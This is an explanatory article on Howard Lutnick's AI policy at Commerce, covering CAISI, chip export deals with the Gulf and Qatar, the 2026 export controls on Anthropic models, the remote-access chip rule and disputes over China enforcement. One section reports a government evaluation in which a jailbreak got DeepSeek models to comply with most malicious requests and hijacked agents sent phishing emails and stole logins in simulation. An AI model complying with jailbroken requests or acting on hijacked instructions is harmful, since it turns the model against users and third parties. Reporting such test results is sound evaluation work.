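Lutnick has explained his department's AI work mostly in short press statements and in testimony before he took office. He has claimed that officials used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that the United States is safer when other countries use American AI. He also wants the government to keep testing AI models for security risks. His department can block exports of chips and models, so its export decisions are a practical test of these claims.

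### The argument in his own words

At his Senate confirmation hearing on 29 January 2025, Lutnick said he wanted Commerce to issue AI standards modeled on NIST's cybersecurity guidance. In that exchange, which Senator Thune's office (2025) published, he called American cyber rules "the gold standard of the world". MeriTalk quoted him as favoring a "light touch model in AI", with American standards that other countries would follow.

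He made the accusation of censorship on 3 June 2025, when he turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," he said in the Commerce Department release, adding that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He gave no example. The institute is an odd target, because it tested models by agreement with their developers and had no power to regulate them. His complaint about regulation better fits the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had little to do with censorship but would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

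In the same statement, Lutnick kept the security tests, saying CAISI would evaluate commercial systems "while ensuring they remain secure to our national security standards". He also gave it the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Less regulation of that kind would make the technology easier to sell.

He made the case for exports most directly on 1 April 2026, when the call for proposals opened. In a statement in Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad*, he said that promoting full-stack packages was "strengthening our economic and national security" and deepening ties with allies, but he did not explain how. One possible reason, suggested by his comments on DeepSeek, is that a country that does not use American AI may come to rely on an adversary's.

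Lutnick does not appear to have commented publicly on the edit to the AI RMF. In February 2026, ten industry groups, including the American Bankers Association and the Business Software Alliance, wrote to him in defense of the framework, calling it "the ideal vehicle" for carrying out the administration's priorities, according to Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026). Lobbyists told Axios they expected some changes but feared a broad rewrite, which could disrupt companies' compliance work and prompt states to write their own versions. Axios did not report a reply from Lutnick.

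The AI RMF is already the kind of voluntary guidance Lutnick praised at his hearing, which is a reason to keep most of it. But his complaint about censorship resembles the White House's reason for the edit. Asked about Trump's order against federal censorship, he promised in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025) to follow the president's executive orders "to the fullest extent of the law". He probably accepts the edit, although it is a recommendation rather than an order.

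### The DeepSeek evaluation

Lutnick's best evidence for continued testing is CAISI's study of three DeepSeek models, which the department published on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared them with three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model on 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others it had built with universities and federal agencies.

The largest differences were in security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to be hijacked. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

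The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model matched the performance of DeepSeek's best at 35 percent lower cost on average.

Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's results justify caution about the DeepSeek models it tested, but not a warning about foreign AI in general. CAISI tested models from a single Chinese company and none from allied countries, and the exports program accepts some foreign open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) noted that DeepSeek had released a newer model that same week. The cost result concerns only one American model.

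The evaluation also complicates Lutnick's charge of censorship. The American models resisted jailbreaking better largely because their developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests, and the AI Safety Institute existed to test such safeguards. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Counting them required CAISI to judge which political claims were false, although the White House wants references to misinformation removed from the AI RMF. The administration could reasonably reply that foreign state propaganda differs from Americans' opinions, but the instruction to NIST does not make that distinction.

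### Chip sales to the Gulf

The department put the argument for exports into practice in November 2025, when it approved chip sales to two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain. G42 is also central to a wider agreement with the United Arab Emirates. The department describes a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi as part of a planned five-gigawatt campus that G42 is building with American partners.

Commerce announced a larger agreement with Qatar on 23 November 2026. The department agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, more than four times the combined limit of 70,000 for G42 and Humain, although the chips may differ in power. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. Commerce said the deal includes rules on physical and remote access and requires operators to check who their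 customers are.

These terms give some support to Lutnick's claim that exports can improve security, because American companies would operate about two-thirds of the chips and control who uses them. The exports also had a clear commercial motive, since Commerce valued them at tens of billions of dollars and linked them to an economic agreement Trump had made with Qatar in May 2025. Trump set the direction, and Lutnick's department arranged the licenses and conditions.

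The security benefit depends on enforcement by BIS. In written questions in early 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell cited a statement by Lutnick's predecessor that BIS had the same budget as a decade earlier and twice as many license requests. Lutnick agreed that proper resources were "critical" but named no figure. Each new Gulf agreement adds to the bureau's monitoring work.

### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic

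In the second week of June 2026, the administration used export controls to restrict foreign access to Fable 5, a model from the American AI developer Anthropic, after a disagreement over whether the company could deploy it safely. The controls also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models, its most advanced at the time, for all users, probably because an online service cannot easily separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

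The government relaxed the controls in two steps. In late June, Lutnick said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" to give companies and government agencies access to Mythos, according to Zimmermann (2026) in *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a national security review.

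Critics thought the export controls would do lasting damage. Axios collected their objections while the controls were in force, and 凤凰网科技's *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026) relayed them in Chinese. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the sudden and arbitrary ban showed that policymakers no longer valued the strategy behind the exports program. An unnamed industry source argued that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if Washington could turn it off at any time. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association said the government seemed to be picking winners and losers.

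The problem is worse for a full-stack package than for a single product, because losing one layer can disable the rest. A hospital abroad that had built its software around Fable 5 would still have had its servers and data that June, but no model to run. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who thought the program was still worth joining, advised companies to prepare a backup for any part of their stack that a government decision might remove. He also thought the Anthropic case might be a one-off.

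White House spokesman Kush Desai defended the controls as part of balancing AI innovation with national security. The argument for acting early is sound, because if a model can help people do serious harm, restricting it after they have used it may be too late. The controls also follow from Lutnick's support for security testing, since tests are of little use if nobody can act on a bad result.

Still, the critics have a point about how the government acted. Anthropic's foreign customers could have complained about "regulations" in the name of national security, much as Lutnick had a year earlier. Commerce could reassure buyers by publishing its conditions for restricting a model and giving existing customers time to switch.

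The controls do not seem to have deterred sellers. The exports program received 78 applications by its deadline of 30 June, the day Commerce lifted the last restrictions. But many consortia had probably prepared their proposals before the dispute, and the number provides little evidence about buyers, who were the critics' main concern.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Export controls on chips had left a gap. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent time on them in a data center in another country. On 15 November 2026, BIS released a rule to restrict this, and it took effect four days later. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains these main changes:

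- **Remote access.** Exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there.
- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips need a license to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.
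- **Chip manufacturing.** Chipmakers have fewer ways to show that a chip made for certain foreign designers falls outside the controls.
- **The AI Diffusion Rule.** BIS formally repealed it.

The limit on remote access is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. BIS counts linked data centers together so that an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a large customer among several sites.

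A cloud company with a data center in Malaysia is exempt from the new Malaysian license requirement if it is American-owned, but it would still need a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer. A Chinese online shop could use the same computing power to recommend products, because the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a license.

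The stated purpose of the export rules is to keep American computing power from helping rivals develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks and spread "weaponized disinformation". Lutnick's department therefore treats disinformation as a security threat in its export rules, while NIST has been instructed to remove references to misinformation from its AI guidance.

Lutnick's part in the rule is unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It is unusual for an agency to say this about its own regulation, and it suggests that others in the administration had taken the lead on chip controls, or at least that Commerce wanted the public to know who was responsible for this rule.

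One provision of the November rule, under which Commerce may consider import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, resembles an idea of Lutnick's. At his confirmation hearing, he compared export controls without tariffs behind them to "a whack-a-mole model", as Channels TV (2025) reported. In March 2025, he told a BIS conference that the administration would try to include export controls in trade deals, according to Shepardson.

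The rule may also affect the exports program. A local company in Indonesia or Brazil that wants to own its chips now faces an extra licensing step, while an American cloud provider in the same country can avoid it. This favors packages that American companies operate and makes the program less attractive to governments that want control over their own AI.

### The dispute over chip exports to China

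Lutnick had promised to be tough on China. In January 2025, he told senators that DeepSeek had found ways around the controls on Nvidia chips. "Stop using our tools to compete with us," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025).

Members of Congress soon complained that the administration was doing the opposite. In July 2025, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Lutnick that the administration was using chip controls as leverage in trade talks with Beijing. That December, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. The House Select Committee on China (2025) warned Lutnick that progress in AI depends on total computing power, so many somewhat weaker chips could still help China. In January 2026, the House Select Committee on China (2026)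 wrote to him again, citing reports that the Chinese military had begun using DeepSeek's models.

The main dispute is about enforcement. BIS keeps the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts companies' access to American technology. By mid-November 2026, the government had added nobody to it since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to a Reuters story reprinted as *White House weighs Commerce Secretary Lutnick's ouster amid Nvidia export concerns* (2026). Reuters had reported that the administration held off on adding more than 100 companies, and that Commerce feared increasing tensions with China. The companies included DeepSeek, whose AI Lutnick had called dangerous.

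Lawmakers have focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought more than $4.8 billion of advanced Nvidia chips from June 2024 and that US officials suspect of diverting some to China. Commerce began investigating it in 2024. *After Jensen Huang is Howard Lutnick the prime target* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026), a critical commentary, cites press reports that Commerce later paused the investigation and resisted other departments' calls to blacklist the company. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, State, War and the US Trade Representative had for months supported blacklisting it. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, the day it announced the Qatar deal.

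These accounts don't establish how much of the delay was Lutnick's decision. Axios reported that he had stalled a crackdown that Trump wanted. But others outside Commerce also wanted to avoid a confrontation with Beijing, and the H200 sales were Trump's decision. Bessent's statement is the strongest evidence against Lutnick's department because it comes from inside the cabinet, though Bessent was also defending his own side of a dispute.

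Criticism has come from both parties. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Lutnick and his export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, explain why they had not closed loopholes. Asked whether Lutnick should lose his job, Republican Senator John Kennedy said, "I don't know yet." Republican Representative Brian Mast wanted an investigation but said he had confidence in the secretary. House Democrats are examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead, influenced his decisions on chips.

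Lutnick denies any wrongdoing. On 16 November, Trump said that Lutnick had "done a very good job" and that he did not plan to replace him, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says He Has No Plans to Fire Lutnick* (2026).

Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December and then withdrew. The committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, called the withdrawal "troubling and potentially telling" and threatened to compel him to appear (*US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports*, 2026). The two sides first settled on a sworn interview, which CNBC reported would be behind closed doors. A Commerce spokesperson said Lutnick looked forward to "clearing the air" (Stanciuc, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*, 2026).

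That arrangement lasted about a day. On 2 December Lutnick wrote on X, "You guys want a public hearing? I have nothing to hide" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *'Nobody likes Lutnik'*). The next day the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) confirmed that he would testify in public on 17 December. As of early December he was still secretary, although CNN reported that some of Trump's advisers had discussed dismissing him. Warren becomes the committee's chair in January.
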